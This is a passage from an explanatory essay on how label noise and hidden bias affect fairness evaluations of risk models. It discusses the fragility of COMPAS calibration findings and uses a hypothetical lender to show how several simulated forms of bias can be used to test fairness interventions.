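Other findings are fragile. COMPAS appears well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score have similar rearrest rates. In one test, 20 defendants who reoffended without being caught would overturn this finding if they all had a score of 8. On sentencing data from Pennsylvania, the researchers' own tool appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, that could account for the whole discrepancy.

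Bounds that rest on so few assumptions can be very wide. The AUC of COMPAS for white defendants is about 0.69 on the recorded labels, but with $\alpha$ at 12% the true value could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. Fogliato and colleagues can narrow such ranges by assuming, for example, that every reoffender in a group has the same chance of escaping arrest.

*Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) objects that this kind of analysis still relies on a small set of benchmarks, which cover few types and levels of label noise. The paper therefore manipulates the noise directly. Bounds can show whether a finding about an existing model would still hold if a given number of labels were wrong, while bias injection can show how such errors would affect an intervention.

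### Trying several forms of bias

A lender that has identified a plausible bias can test interventions on more than one version of it. Suppose its files mark 60% of men and 40% of women as creditworthy, and it suspects the clerks. It could simulate equally creditworthy groups and reproduce the 40% in three ways:

- Take the same amount off every woman's score.
- Mark down a third of the creditworthy women at random.
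- Mark women down only if they have few resources.

Equal opportunity should do well on the second version and badly on the first. Group-specific cut-offs may fail on the third, because the clerks have ranked some women in the wrong order. If one intervention improves decisions in all three versions, the lender has a better reason to try it than if it had run only one simulation.

The lender should add a fourth version in which the gap is real, since the files would fit that too. It could then recheck a random sample of the women marked as uncreditworthy. About a third of those women would be creditworthy in the first three versions, and almost none in the fourth. The pattern of mistakes could also help distinguish the first three, because a fixed penalty mostly affects women near the cut-off, while random errors are not concentrated there.

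Akpinar and colleagues suggest that people who know which type of bias their data contain could add more of it to the real data, see how unfairness and the effect of an intervention change, and extrapolate. They leave testing this idea to future work. The extrapolation would need care, because a trend measured over a small range can reverse, as an ordinary model's score on biased labels did in Wick and colleagues' simulations.
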